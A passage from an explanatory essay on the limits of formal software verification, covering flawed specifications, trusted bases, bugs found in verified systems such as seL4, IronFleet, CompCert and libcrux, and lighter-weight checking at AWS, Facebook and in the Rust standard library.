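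Partial properties work best when people agree on them and can state them without describing the rest of the system. But a program can satisfy them and still be useless, like the transfer function that does nothing. De Moura reports that an AI agent translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. This property is important, but two functions that return their input unchanged also satisfy it without compressing anything. The Lean version had also passed the library's existing tests, which such a pair would presumably fail. Dodds's objection still applies to the parts of a system that no property covers.

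### The old version as the specification

When programmers replace an existing system, they can require the new version to behave like the old one. AWS did this when it replaced its authorisation engine. The old engine, written in Java, had been in use for about a decade and had no formal description. The team worked out a specification from its code and documentation, then proved that the specification had 52 properties they expected, such as that a denial always overrides permission. They wrote a new engine and verified it against this specification.

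They still had to check that the specification matched the old engine. Throughout 2023, they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared the answers. The comparison revealed rare cases in which the specification had missed some detail of the old engine's behaviour. The team needed eight versions before the two engines agreed on all 10^15 requests in the final comparison. The project took four years, and a third of the effort went into testing and validation. AWS deployed the new engine in 2024, and it was three times as fast as the old one.

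A system that handles over a billion requests a second receives 10^15 of them in less than 12 days, so even a comparison of that size could have missed a kind of request that occurs only once a month.

This approach suited the engine because its output is one of three answers and depends only on the request and the policies, and because AWS had a vast supply of real requests to test. The result of opening a web page is much harder to compare automatically, because it depends on timing, fonts, screen size and what the user does next. The method also treats the old system's behaviour as correct. If the old engine wrongly allowed some request, a faithful specification would require the new engine to allow it too. A new feature has no old version to copy, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

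### When the target moves

A specification written before release may be wrong afterwards because users respond to the system. Suppose the bank's fee of 1 per transfer leads customers to save up small payments and send them together. Shops complain about late payments, so the bank replaces the fee with a percentage of the amount. The original specification was what the bank wanted at the time, and the bank learned that it wanted something else only by watching its customers.

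Users also come to rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Before the fee, a transfer from an account to itself changed nothing. An accounting firm might have used such transfers to check that an account was still open, and its clients would now pay the fee for every check. The bank's specification allows this, but the firm would call it a bug. This is an example of Hyrum's law: with enough users, somebody will depend on each observable behaviour of a system. Such dependence helps explain why the AWS team copied the old engine so closely.

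Written documents then become outdated. In 2005, Linus Torvalds argued that people who appeal to a specification have usually ignored some device that doesn't follow it. *It’s official...specs are “bad”* (2005) agrees that reality always differs from the specification, but does not conclude that people should stop writing specifications. *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* describes two ways to keep the code consistent with the specification. One is to generate the code from the specification, and the other is to prove that separately written code matches it. Both require a more detailed specification, which is much harder to write than one that only has to guide people.

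### Missing, wrong or unreadable

Dodds's argument is about specifications that don't exist. Two other problems can look similar because they also leave people with software they did not want, but the three problems need different remedies. If a specification is missing, someone has to decide what it should require, as the PDF Association did for embedded images, because proof cannot replace those decisions.

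A large system can also have a specification that is wrong. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes such an error in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Other researchers switched off the part that recognised repeated requests with a small patch, and the damaged system still passed verification. This resembles the double payment from the bank's phone app, but here the fault was in the specification of the whole system and not only in the contracts of its parts.

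One cause of such errors is a specification that permits too much. Silva and colleagues built a tool that looks for such specifications by changing a program until it finds a version that still passes verification but gives a different result on some input. In one case, a function was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step was too long. The specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned 0 would pass, even though the correct answer was 462 for a ladder whose only rung was at height 463, with a maximum step of 1.

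A benchmark had still labelled that specification "strong". In one group of the benchmark's programs, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong allowed more than one result for some input. People labelled a different collection of 218 programs more accurately. The tool disagreed with 20 of their labels, and in 19 of those cases they had judged a specification strong when it was not. Some of this freedom may be harmless. For example, a function that finds the elements two lists share might be allowed to return them in any order. The figures therefore include permissive specifications as well as wrong ones.

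A specification can also allow exactly one result and require the wrong one. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], which could mean keeping one copy of each number, giving [1, 2, 3, 4], or removing every number that has a duplicate, giving [1, 3, 4]. A precise specification of either would pass a test for permissiveness, and only the person who made the request can say which is right. Even when the meaning is settled, a specification can easily allow wrong results. Lahiri's condition for the second meaning requires the result to contain every number that occurs once in the input and no others, which still allows [1, 1, 3, 4].

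Daniel Jackson's slides *a new way to think about specifications* (2018) give an example with much more serious consequences, the landing of an Airbus A320 in Warsaw in 1993. The designers wanted to disable a system while the aircraft was in the air. The specification disabled it when the wheels were not turning, but wheels can also fail to turn when they slide on a wet runway, so code that followed the specification perfectly would still have done the wrong thing.

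Finally, a specification can be right but too difficult for the people who must approve it to understand. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* says a typical project produces something like a thousand-line theorem whose exact meaning matters a great deal, but which the client probably can't understand. Dodds says he has not read the formal model of the seL4 kernel in detail, and guesses that most seL4 users haven't either. They rely on the summary that the kernel "has been formally verified".

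Galois published a list of 30 or 40 caveats to its proofs about AWS LibCrypto, a cryptographic library. The list helped, but a reader must know the library well to understand it. Caveats also tend to disappear as people pass a result along. The engineers may receive a simplified list, their manager may receive only the main result, and the publicity department may then announce that the system has no bugs.

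De Moura suggests that AI systems could explain formal specifications in plain language, which would make the specifications accessible to more people. But the proof covers only the formal text, so a client who approves a plausible but inaccurate explanation has not approved what the team proved.

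## What lies outside the proof

A bank could have a specification that everyone understands, and a complete proof that its ledger meets it, and still lose money because a disk failed to save a balance. The proof assumes that the disk works. Everything that must be right for a proof to hold true of the running system makes up its trusted base. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, include the specification, the verification tools, and the libraries, operating system and hardware on which the program runs. For the ledger, the trusted base has at least six parts:

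- The statement proved, with any axioms the proof uses.
- The checker, and the scripts that run it and report its answer.
- The compiler, which must produce machine instructions that do what the verified code does.
- The hardware model. The ledger's proof assumes that a balance in memory keeps its value until a program changes it.
- Unverified libraries, such as one that saves the balances to disk.
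- The operating system, which must stop other programs from writing to the ledger's memory.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof about the seL4 kernel leaves out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of C, which are boot code, according to Trustworthy Systems. Nearly a fifth of the kernel's source code was therefore in the trusted base. The team's own account, *seL4*, lists four main assumptions:

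- The boot code leaves the kernel in a correct state. The theorems describe a kernel that is already running, so they need a correct starting point, just as the ledger's invariant does.
- The assembly code correctly saves and restores the processor's registers. Some assembly functions also manage its caches, and the team assumed that these don't affect the memory the C code uses. They note that this is true only if the kernel uses the functions correctly.
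- The GCC compiler follows the C standard, and the team's formal model of C matches both the standard and the particular processor.
- The hardware works correctly.

The kernel's handling of its own virtual memory is a borderline case. The proof treats the kernel's memory as one consistent range of addresses. The team justified this with an informal argument, supported by some machine-checked properties.

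A bug in the proof checker is a smaller worry, because the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small and separable from the rest. The team say an independent checker could be written in a few hundred lines.

The later seL4 proofs extend to the compiled binary, so they require trust in a model of the processor's instructions instead of trust in the compiler, GCC. They do not cover the boot code or the hand-written assembly, because these were never part of the verified C code, and they still assume that the hardware works.

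The hardware assumption has already caused trouble. Researchers proved that information in seL4 flows through storage only where the security policy allows it. Spectre, a flaw in how processors run instructions ahead of time, was discovered five years later and violated this property, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security. Spectre could also be said to fall outside the theorem, since it leaks data through timing and the theorem covered only storage. Either way, seL4 could leak secrets even though its proof was still valid.

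### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca and colleagues investigated how often such assumptions fail in practice. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code, specifications and documentation, and wrote tests. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made calls to the operating system fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

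They found 16 bugs. Most were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 11 | Verdi erased its old copy of the data before safely writing a new one, so a crash in between lost both |
| Specification | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested the wrong variable and could never fail |
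| Verification tools | 3 | When the solver crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed |

One of Chapar's bugs came from undocumented behaviour in a standard library function that sends messages between servers. If a message was too large for a network packet, sending failed, but the function kept the beginning of the message in a buffer. It could then join this fragment to later messages and produce a correctly formatted packet containing commands that no client had sent.

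Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols that keep the servers consistent and found none. However, one crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified source. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function that listed the missing entries ran out of stack memory. The proof about that function did not cover its memory use.

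The developers confirmed all the problems but disagreed about what some of them meant. IronFleet's team did not consider the missing exactly-once requirement a bug, because they did not think the property they had proved included it. Chapar's developers replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as their model describes. That is correct, but Chapar used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, which the model did not account for.

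The bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edge of the verified code, partly because the study excluded faults in operating systems, hardware and verifiers.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested 11 C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. According to Fonseca and colleagues' summary, the tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the verified compiler CompCert. None of those 11 was in an area covered by the correctness proof, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*, an essay defending verification. The other ten compilers averaged more than 31 bugs each, but the comparison is rough because CompCert is smaller than some of them.

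CompCert also depends on a good deal of unverified software. Its developers wrote it in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, and an unverified program translates it into OCaml. The OCaml compiler and the software that supports OCaml programs as they run are also unverified.

Other researchers later found faults inside CompCert's verified parts. *SoK* describes two that Kang and colleagues discovered. A verified analysis had a bug because its specification required too little, and a verified helper function had one because its proof used an invalid axiom. The proof checker worked correctly in both cases, and the mistakes were in the specification and the axiom it was given.

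### The dispute over libcrux

A more recent case is libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library by the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another involved a 32-bit counter in hpke-rs that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key. Such reuse can let an attacker read or forge messages.

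A third was in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures, a type designed to resist quantum computers. As Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026) explains, the code must reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the limit should have been 130,994, but a doubled constant raised it to 262,066. The encoding cannot represent anything above 131,072, so the check could never reject a signature. (Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's company, and it calls Cryspen "CE Labs".)

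The other four faults were in specifications and proofs. One specification used the wrong constant for rounding. To divide by N and round to the nearest whole number, a program can add N/2, divide, and drop the remainder. The specification divided by 2^d, so it should have added half of 2^d, but it added 1,664, which is correct only for a different function. With d = 1, it returned 832 for an input of 0, where the correct result is 0. A second specification left out a required transformation, and a third defined the product of x and y as x times x. The fourth fault was a lemma stating that 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit in a single bit.

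None of these four faults made the running code wrong. But correct rounding code cannot be proved to match an incorrect specification, so the mismatch showed that the proof had never been checked. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) traces the problem to the build system, which by default accepted the relevant modules' proofs without checking them, though the project's documentation still listed those modules as fully verified. The mistake in multiplication arose instead because the library's proofs relied on axioms about that operation, which a checker accepts without proof.

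On 12 February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a Cryspen researcher who helped to develop libcrux, defended the project in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledges two bugs in unverified code, including one he introduced himself, but says that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and that developers must reverify all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software replied the same day with the three faults in specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. These faults do not contradict Bhargavan's first claim if it refers only to running code with checked proofs. However, Symbolic Software found no automated configuration that turned on the slowest checks, which is hard to reconcile with his claim about reverification.

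Symbolic Software says it proposed fixes that Cryspen closed, and that Cryspen blocked its account and later adopted the fixes. Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi in an advisory with first reporting two of the faults. On 4 March it fixed two more in ML-DSA and credited Kobeissi again. In the security policy in its *libcrux 0.0.4*, Cryspen now promises an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a flyingpenguin blog post sympathetic to Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Kobeissi's company has an interest in the dispute, since it sells cryptographic audits and has released a competitor to hpke-rs. But anyone can check the faults in the public code, and Cryspen has confirmed several of them.

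Bhargavan also describes the record of HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, and 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users reported bugs in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1% of the total. He gives no exact counts and is describing a project he helped develop, but the pattern matches what Fonseca and colleagues found.

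### When the verified model is not the program that runs

To verify libcrux, Cryspen uses a tool called hax, which translates Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs about programs. The proofs are about the translation, so they apply to the Rust code only if the two behave the same way. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes several ways the proofs can fail to cover what the Rust code does.

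In the translation, a program stops if an addition produces a number too large to store. In Rust's release mode, which developers use for finished software, the result wraps around to a small number instead, and the program continues. This kind of wrapping caused the counter in hpke-rs to fail.

A programmer can also tell hax to assume something without proof. If someone added the assumption "a and b differ" to the original transfer function from the ledger, the proof that the total stays constant would succeed. The Rust compiler would ignore the assumption, and Alice could still create money by paying herself.

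Some operations have no definition in the F* library. One is rotation, which moves the bits of a number around in a circle. The cipher ChaCha20 rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. Because the library doesn't define the result of a rotation, the proofs would also succeed with 15, 11, 7 and 6, which would make the cipher weak.

Symbolic Software wrote five small programs to demonstrate gaps of this kind, rather than finding them in released software. F* fully verified three of the programs, and the other two failed verification because of an unrelated limitation in F*. Symbolic Software also confirmed that hax genuinely verifies simple code, such as loops with a fixed number of rounds and arithmetic within explicit limits.

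### Why the boundary grows with the system

Suppose the bank turns its ledger into an online service. The service needs a database, a network library, disks in two data centres and a configuration file listing the servers' addresses. To prove something about the whole service, the programmers need a model of each of these. The disk model must describe what is left on the disk if the power fails halfway through a write, and the network model must allow for a message arriving twice.

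Fonseca and colleagues' results suggest that such models easily go wrong. Five of the 11 shim bugs concerned communication, three concerned disks and three concerned limits on size or memory. Each of the three systems had its own shim layer, so a fix in one did not help the others. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and no shim bugs, which suggests that verifying more of a system can help. But each newly verified component adds assumptions about whatever lies beneath it.

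A model can also become false after people have checked it. Cryptographers write code that takes the same time whatever the secret key is, so that nobody can work out the key from the timing. Bhargavan says clever compilers can turn such code into code that branches, which may take different times for different keys. A compiler upgrade could do this even if nobody changes the source code or the proof.

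The number of possible environments grows too. A service that runs on three types of processor, with two compilers and four versions of an operating system, has 24 possible environments, and its developers may have tested only a few. The more assumptions a proof depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each assumption has a 99% chance of staying true for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them hold is about 90% for ten assumptions and about 37% for a hundred. These numbers are invented, but a large system can easily have more than a hundred dependencies.

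Verifying only a design leaves all of the code that implements it in the trusted base. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells testing, discusses bugs in implementations of Raft, a protocol for keeping servers consistent. Raft's formal specification covers only the core of the protocol.

### Can a proof be about a machine?

Philosophical objections to program verification are much older than these studies. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read its proof, discuss it and use it. They argued that proofs about programs would not earn trust this way because they are long and tedious, so few people would read them.

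Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do. A proof can establish what happens on an abstract machine, because the axioms define how that machine works, but whether a physical computer behaves the same way is an empirical question.

Much of the 1979 argument does not apply to machine-checked proofs, because nobody has to read 200,000 lines of Isabelle if a small program has checked every step. But people still have to read the specification and the axioms and make sure the checker ran. Kobeissi's company found the wrong rounding constant in libcrux by reading the specification, and this kind of reading is much like the social process De Millo and colleagues had in mind.

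Defenders of verification mostly accept Fetzer's point but deny that it makes proofs useless. The seL4 team write that formal verification "can never be absolute", but they think the proof lets reviewers stop worrying about the verified C code and concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. A structural engineer's calculation is also about a model of a bridge, but it is still a good reason to choose one design over another. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares verification to a ratchet. When engineers discover a property they had overlooked, such as constant timing, they can specify and prove it without losing what they had already proved. This works only if somebody maintains the proofs and the assumptions remain true.

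Tests can help with those assumptions because they run on the actual machine. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that focus on the edge of the verified code and detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The objection has returned in debates about AI safety. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says that each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. He has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used testing library, and likes formal verification as one method among several. He objects to proposals to prove an AI system safe relative to a formal model of the world because, he argues, someone must then show that the model is accurate enough. One of his examples is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which he estimates would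 take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* replies that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everyday phenomena. Even if that is true, someone would still have to derive the behaviour of a cell or a processor from it. The Spectre attack used behaviour that people had left out when they modelled the processor, although it involved no unknown physics.

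### Reading the fault record

In these systems, code with a checked proof has had few faults in the properties proved, and most of the known exceptions trace back to specifications, axioms or tools. Fonseca and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that verified code can violate its intended property only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

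It is harder to say how much proof contributes to the reliability of a whole system. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems. Twelve were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system, so proving all four protocols correct would alone have prevented about 2% of the sample. Storage or management tools accounted for 390. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, but they caution against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are mature products with far more features and users.

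## Narrower guarantees that keep pace with large codebases

Fonseca and colleagues found most bugs in the storage and management tools, which few teams would choose to verify. Finding such bugs requires checking a large amount of ordinary code and rechecking it whenever it changes. Companies already do this with techniques from formal verification, on codebases of up to 100 million lines, but they get weaker guarantees than functional correctness.

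A verification method can give a weaker guarantee in four ways. It can prove only a narrow property, such as the absence of memory errors. It can check only some inputs, such as lists of up to ten entries. It can cover only part of the code, or only a model of it. Or it can be unsound, meaning that it may miss violations of the property it checks. Most practical tools combine several of these limits.

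### One property in all the code

Memory safety, as checked by the Rust compiler, is the most widely used guarantee of this kind. Each piece of data in a Rust program has one owner. At any moment, the program may have either several read-only references to the data or a single reference that can write to it. The compiler rejects code unless it can show that the code follows these rules. This prevents many memory errors and all data races, in which two threads access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes.

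The rule would even prevent the ledger's self-transfer in some designs. If transfer took writable references to two balances, the compiler would reject a call that passed the same balance twice. But programmers usually look accounts up by number, and the compiler doesn't check whether the two numbers differ, so it accepts a transfer from account 7 to account 7.

Rust also lets programmers mark code as unsafe, which permits a few operations that the compiler cannot check, such as following a raw pointer. Cook, Delmas and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, count about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library that nearly every Rust program uses, and 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code. A program written entirely in safe Rust is therefore free of memory errors only if the compiler and the unsafe code that the program relies on are correct. Developers have reported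 more than 74 soundness bugs in the past three years.

### Bounded checks of Rust's standard library

Since November 2024, the Rust Foundation has run a contest, with cash rewards, to prove that the standard library has no undefined behaviour. These are errors, such as reading outside an array, after which the language no longer says what the program will do. Most of the results come from Kani, a model checker for Rust, which works in four steps:

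1. A short program called a harness calls the function with symbolic inputs, which stand for every possible value of their types at once.
2. Kani unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and adds a check at every operation that could go wrong.
3. A solver searches for inputs that would make one of these checks fail.
4. A further check looks for inputs that would make a loop run longer than the unrolled version. If any exist, verification fails.

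Because of the last step, a successful result covers every input that the harness allows. But a person can make that step succeed by limiting the size of the inputs, and the result then doesn't cover larger ones. *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library* (2025) notes that Kani covers all values of an integer but explores arrays and other data structures only up to a finite length. Trusting such a result for larger inputs depends on the "small scope hypothesis", the expectation that most bugs show up on some small input.

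The hypothesis can fail when a program totals bank balances. Suppose a function adds up a list of balances, each below 2^60, in an unsigned 64-bit number. The sum of up to 16 balances always fits, so a check of every list with up to 16 entries would succeed, but the sum of 17 can overflow. Programmers can avoid this limit on list length by supplying a loop invariant, which Kani proves by induction.

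The library has 33,955 functions. Contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand in sixteen months, and the number of new contracts levelled off around October 2025. Cook and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, about 35% of all the functions. The tool skipped more than half of the rest because they were generic, meaning that the caller chooses which types they work on.

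These results are weakest in the code the compiler cannot check. Of the 11,970 functions, 10,194 were safe functions with no unsafe code of their own, although Kani follows their calls into unsafe code elsewhere. Only 806 were unsafe functions, about 11% of all the unsafe functions in the library, and 622 of those had no contract. Cook and colleagues say that such a function may be harmless or may be unsafe because of a property Kani doesn't check. Kani doesn't check for data races or violations of Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory. Counting the manual proofs, contributors have verified 989 functions against formal contracts.

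The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues credit the library's existing tests. That is plausible, but any remaining bugs may be in the unsafe and concurrent code that the tools have not covered. Two of the contest's 29 challenges concern concurrency, and neither has an accepted solution.

Parts of the library can be verified for inputs of any size. VeriFast, a tool based on separation logic, verified 19 linked-list functions for lists of any length. People had to write a contract for each function and make small changes to the code. Another tool then checked that every possible behavior of the original code was also possible in the changed version.

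All the proofs run again whenever someone proposes a change, but on a separate copy of the library. The published results describe the library as of October 2025, while a new version of Rust comes out every six weeks.

### Proofs that rerun on every change to s2n

Amazon verifies deeper properties in a few places where a fault would do the most harm. One is s2n, its implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The proofs cover s2n's random number generator, the handshake that opens a connection, and HMAC, which lets a receiver detect altered messages.

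The HMAC proof has layers that change at different speeds. The published standard defines HMAC in one line, and a proof in Rocq shows that an attacker who doesn't know the key cannot distinguish HMAC's output from random data. That proof has to be rerun only if the definition changes. A second specification describes HMAC as programs use it, with the message arriving in pieces. An automatic tool checks the C code against this second specification after every change to the code.

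This comparison still works after most edits because nobody has to write a proof about a function's body. When a programmer rewrites the code, the tool derives a new formula from it and uses a solver to check whether the formula still matches the specification. Someone may have to edit the proof script if a function's arguments change, but usually not if a programmer adds a data field that doesn't affect the calculation.

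The tool can check only one key length and one message length at a time. The team ran it on all 108 combinations of six hash functions, three key lengths and six message lengths, which takes about ten minutes. The three key lengths cover the three ways the code handles keys. But messages can be up to 16,000 bytes long, so the six message lengths are only a sample, and the team says the result falls short of a full proof. The team also assumes that the hash functions themselves are correct.

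The proofs joined s2n's automatic checks in November 2016. By 2018 they had run 956 times and needed three manual updates, each finished before the review of the code change ended. Many of those runs followed changes elsewhere in s2n, so the low number of updates is weaker evidence of easy upkeep than it seems. The code also suited the method, since s2n has fewer than 10,000 lines and most of its loops have a fixed limit. Even so, HMAC and the random-number generator each took about three months to verify, and the handshake took eight.

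The team also kept a set of deliberately broken versions of the code and confirmed that the proofs failed on each one. A test like this would have exposed the unchecked proofs in libcrux.

AWS chose its other targets in a similar way. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, a survey of the company's methods, reports that engineers used Kani on Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. They proved key properties of the code through which an untrusted virtual machine communicates with the host computer.

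### A proved model beside the shipped code

AWS's proofs for the policy language Cedar cover only a model written in Lean. Tests compare this model with the Rust code that customers use. The model has 1,673 lines, with 5,714 lines of proof. The Rust code for the same components has about 11,600 lines, and another 4,100 lines of parser code have no model.

One theorem states that the model denies any request that a rule forbids, regardless of the other rules. Another states that if the validator, a program that checks rules in advance, accepts a rule, then evaluating it never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. The team knows only that the Rust code gave the same answers as the model on the inputs they tried. They test every supported version daily, for six hours per property.

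According to *How We Built Cedar*, the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator and the tests found 21 in various components. Some of the 21 were in the model, which, for example, rejected a valid form of internet address. One of the four validator bugs made the validator run forever on certain inputs. Random testing had missed it because such inputs were extremely unlikely.

The tests missed at least eight other bugs. In one, the Rust code got Cedar's "in" operation wrong, and the tests never generated an input that revealed it. Cedar uses this operation to decide whether a user belongs to a group, so a mistake could give someone access they shouldn't have. The team fixed this bug before they published the code, but a proof about the Rust code would have ruled out this kind of fault. How much the tests cover depends on their inputs. With one generator, 35.5% of the conditions were simply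 "true" or "false", and a new generator reduced this to 9.7%.

### Checking only the design

A TLA+ model of a design guarantees even less about the shipped code. AWS found that many of its engineers struggled with TLA+, which resembles mathematics more than programming. Since 2019 it has also developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of machines that exchange messages. The S3 storage team used P when it changed S3 so that customers always read the latest version of a file. The model checker found several design errors early in development.

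Wayne (2026), in *How to find bugs in systems that don't exist*, describes choosing between models and tests as a trade-off between breadth and fidelity. A design check covers every possible run of a simplified system, while property-based testing covers a sample of runs of the real one. Verifying the code can provide both breadth and fidelity, but it takes much more work. A TLA+ model of the bank's phone app and server would have revealed the double payment, but not that a programmer had forgotten to save the payment numbers to disk, so that the server lost them when it restarted.

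In 2023, AWS built a tool called PObserve to narrow this gap. It reads the logs of a running system and checks whether the P model allows the logged behavior. This connects the model to the real code, but only for the runs that engineers have recorded.

A system can also fail without violating any of the properties that engineers usually check in a model. Suppose the bank's server can handle 100 requests a second, and customers make 60 payments a second. A short burst leaves more than 1,000 requests waiting, so each new request takes over ten seconds. The phone app resends a payment if it has no confirmation after ten seconds, so each payment now causes at least two requests. The server then receives at least 120 requests a second, and the queue keeps growing after the burst ends. The server still pays each order at most once and answers every request eventually, so it violates neither property.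 AWS calls such failures metastable and uses simulation to study them.

### Continuous reasoning at Facebook

At Facebook, thousands of programmers changed the same code every day, so an analysis that took a week would always describe an old version. O'Hearn (2018) argues in *Continuous Reasoning* that formal reasoning should run automatically as the code changes. His main example is Infer, which checks Java, C++ and Objective-C code for memory errors, data races and similar faults.

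Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, explain how Infer covers tens of millions of lines:

1. It summarises each function. Infer derives an approximate precondition and postcondition from the code, so nobody has to write a contract. One of its analyses rests on separation logic and its frame rule, and guesses what the function needs from memory. If the ledger has a function that finds a customer's account, the summary might record that it returns either an address or null, meaning that there is no such account.
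2. It reuses the summaries. When another function calls this one, Infer consults the summary and does not analyse the code again. If the caller reads a balance without checking for null, Infer reports a possible crash.
3. It analyses only the change. Most summaries stay valid when a programmer edits one function, so Infer does not need to process the rest of the codebase.
4. It reports during code review. Infer compares the old and new versions and comments only on problems that the change introduced, usually within 15 to 20 minutes.

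The time Infer needs for a full analysis can grow roughly in proportion to the number of functions. Unlike the invariants of seL4, the general properties that Infer checks don't increase in number as the program grows.

Summaries also let Infer find bugs that involve several functions. In OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, it followed a null value through four levels of calls to a line where the program would crash. Its full explanation of the bug had 61 steps. The team reported 15 bugs, including this one, to OpenSSL's developers, who fixed them all.

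The timing of the reports mattered as much as the analysis. Facebook first ran Infer overnight on its whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the problems it found to programmers, who fixed almost none. When Facebook ran the same analysis during code review, programmers fixed more than 70% of the reported problems. *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, a set of slides by O'Hearn, dates this lesson to 2014. Programmers explained that a report during review was about code they were already thinking about, while an overnight report interrupted other work and might be about somebody else's code.

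The comparison was not a controlled experiment. The overnight figure comes from only a few dozen reports, and old bugs in working code may seem less urgent than new ones. But a change from almost nothing to 70% is too large to dismiss. The fix rate also measures only how often programmers act on reports, not how many bugs Infer misses.

Infer does miss some bugs, because its developers gave up soundness where it would have slowed them down. They had planned a tool to prove that a program has no data races. Then the engineers of the Android app, who were about to let it run several threads at once, needed help within months. The developers instead built a faster tool, RacerD, and proved that under certain assumptions a theoretical version of it reports only real races. Programmers could therefore take a warning seriously, but a clean result didn't guarantee that a program had no races. In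 the year to March 2018, RacerD's reports led to more than 2,500 fixes, and the team knew of only three Android races it had missed, all because of mistakes in the tool.

### Language models in place of a sound checker

Infer checks general properties, but not whether a particular function does what it is meant to do. FM-Agent uses language models to guess a function's purpose and then look for violations. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) ran it on four systems that coding agents had written. It took about two days and 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

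| System | Type | Lines of code | Functions | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | C compiler | 143,000 | 4,957 | 339 |
| VibeTensor | Machine-learning framework | 108,000 | 3,031 | 141 |
| VibeOS | Operating-system kernel | 15,000 | 452 | 23 |
| Bespoke OLAP | Database engine | 11,000 | 109 | 19 |

FM-Agent starts with the functions that nothing else calls, then works down to the functions they call. For each function, a model writes a precondition and a postcondition in ordinary English, based mainly on what the callers need. The model goes through the code in small blocks, in the style of Hoare's rules, and writes what must be true after each block. If the last of these statements does not imply the postcondition, FM-Agent treats this as a possible bug and tries up to ten times to write a test that triggers it in the whole system. It reports the bug only if one of the tests triggers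 it.

Writing a function's specification from its callers' needs matters when the function's code is wrong. CCC's function for recognising C keywords rejected every word that didn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it missed the keyword "nullptr". A specification that a model wrote from the function's own code contained the same mistake. One written from the callers' needs required the function to recognise all the keywords, which exposed the bug.

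Most of FM-Agent's bug reports are credible because each comes with a test that anyone can run. For CCC and Bespoke OLAP, the tests could compare results with an established compiler or database. Where no such program exists, FM-Agent compares the results with its own specification, so a reported bug may only mean that the code differs from the model's guess about what it should do. A simpler version of FM-Agent found 57 bugs in CCC, while the full version found 339. The simpler version wrote specifications from the code alone and skipped the step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show which change caused the drop.

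FM-Agent uses a language model instead of a proof checker to judge whether each step follows, so finding nothing wrong with a function does not prove that the function is correct. In a preliminary experiment, a model predicted the output of short functions correctly in 438 of 444 cases. If its verdicts on whole functions were wrong equally often, about 67 of CCC's functions would get a wrong verdict, and nobody would know which ones. The real number could be much higher or lower because the two tasks are different.

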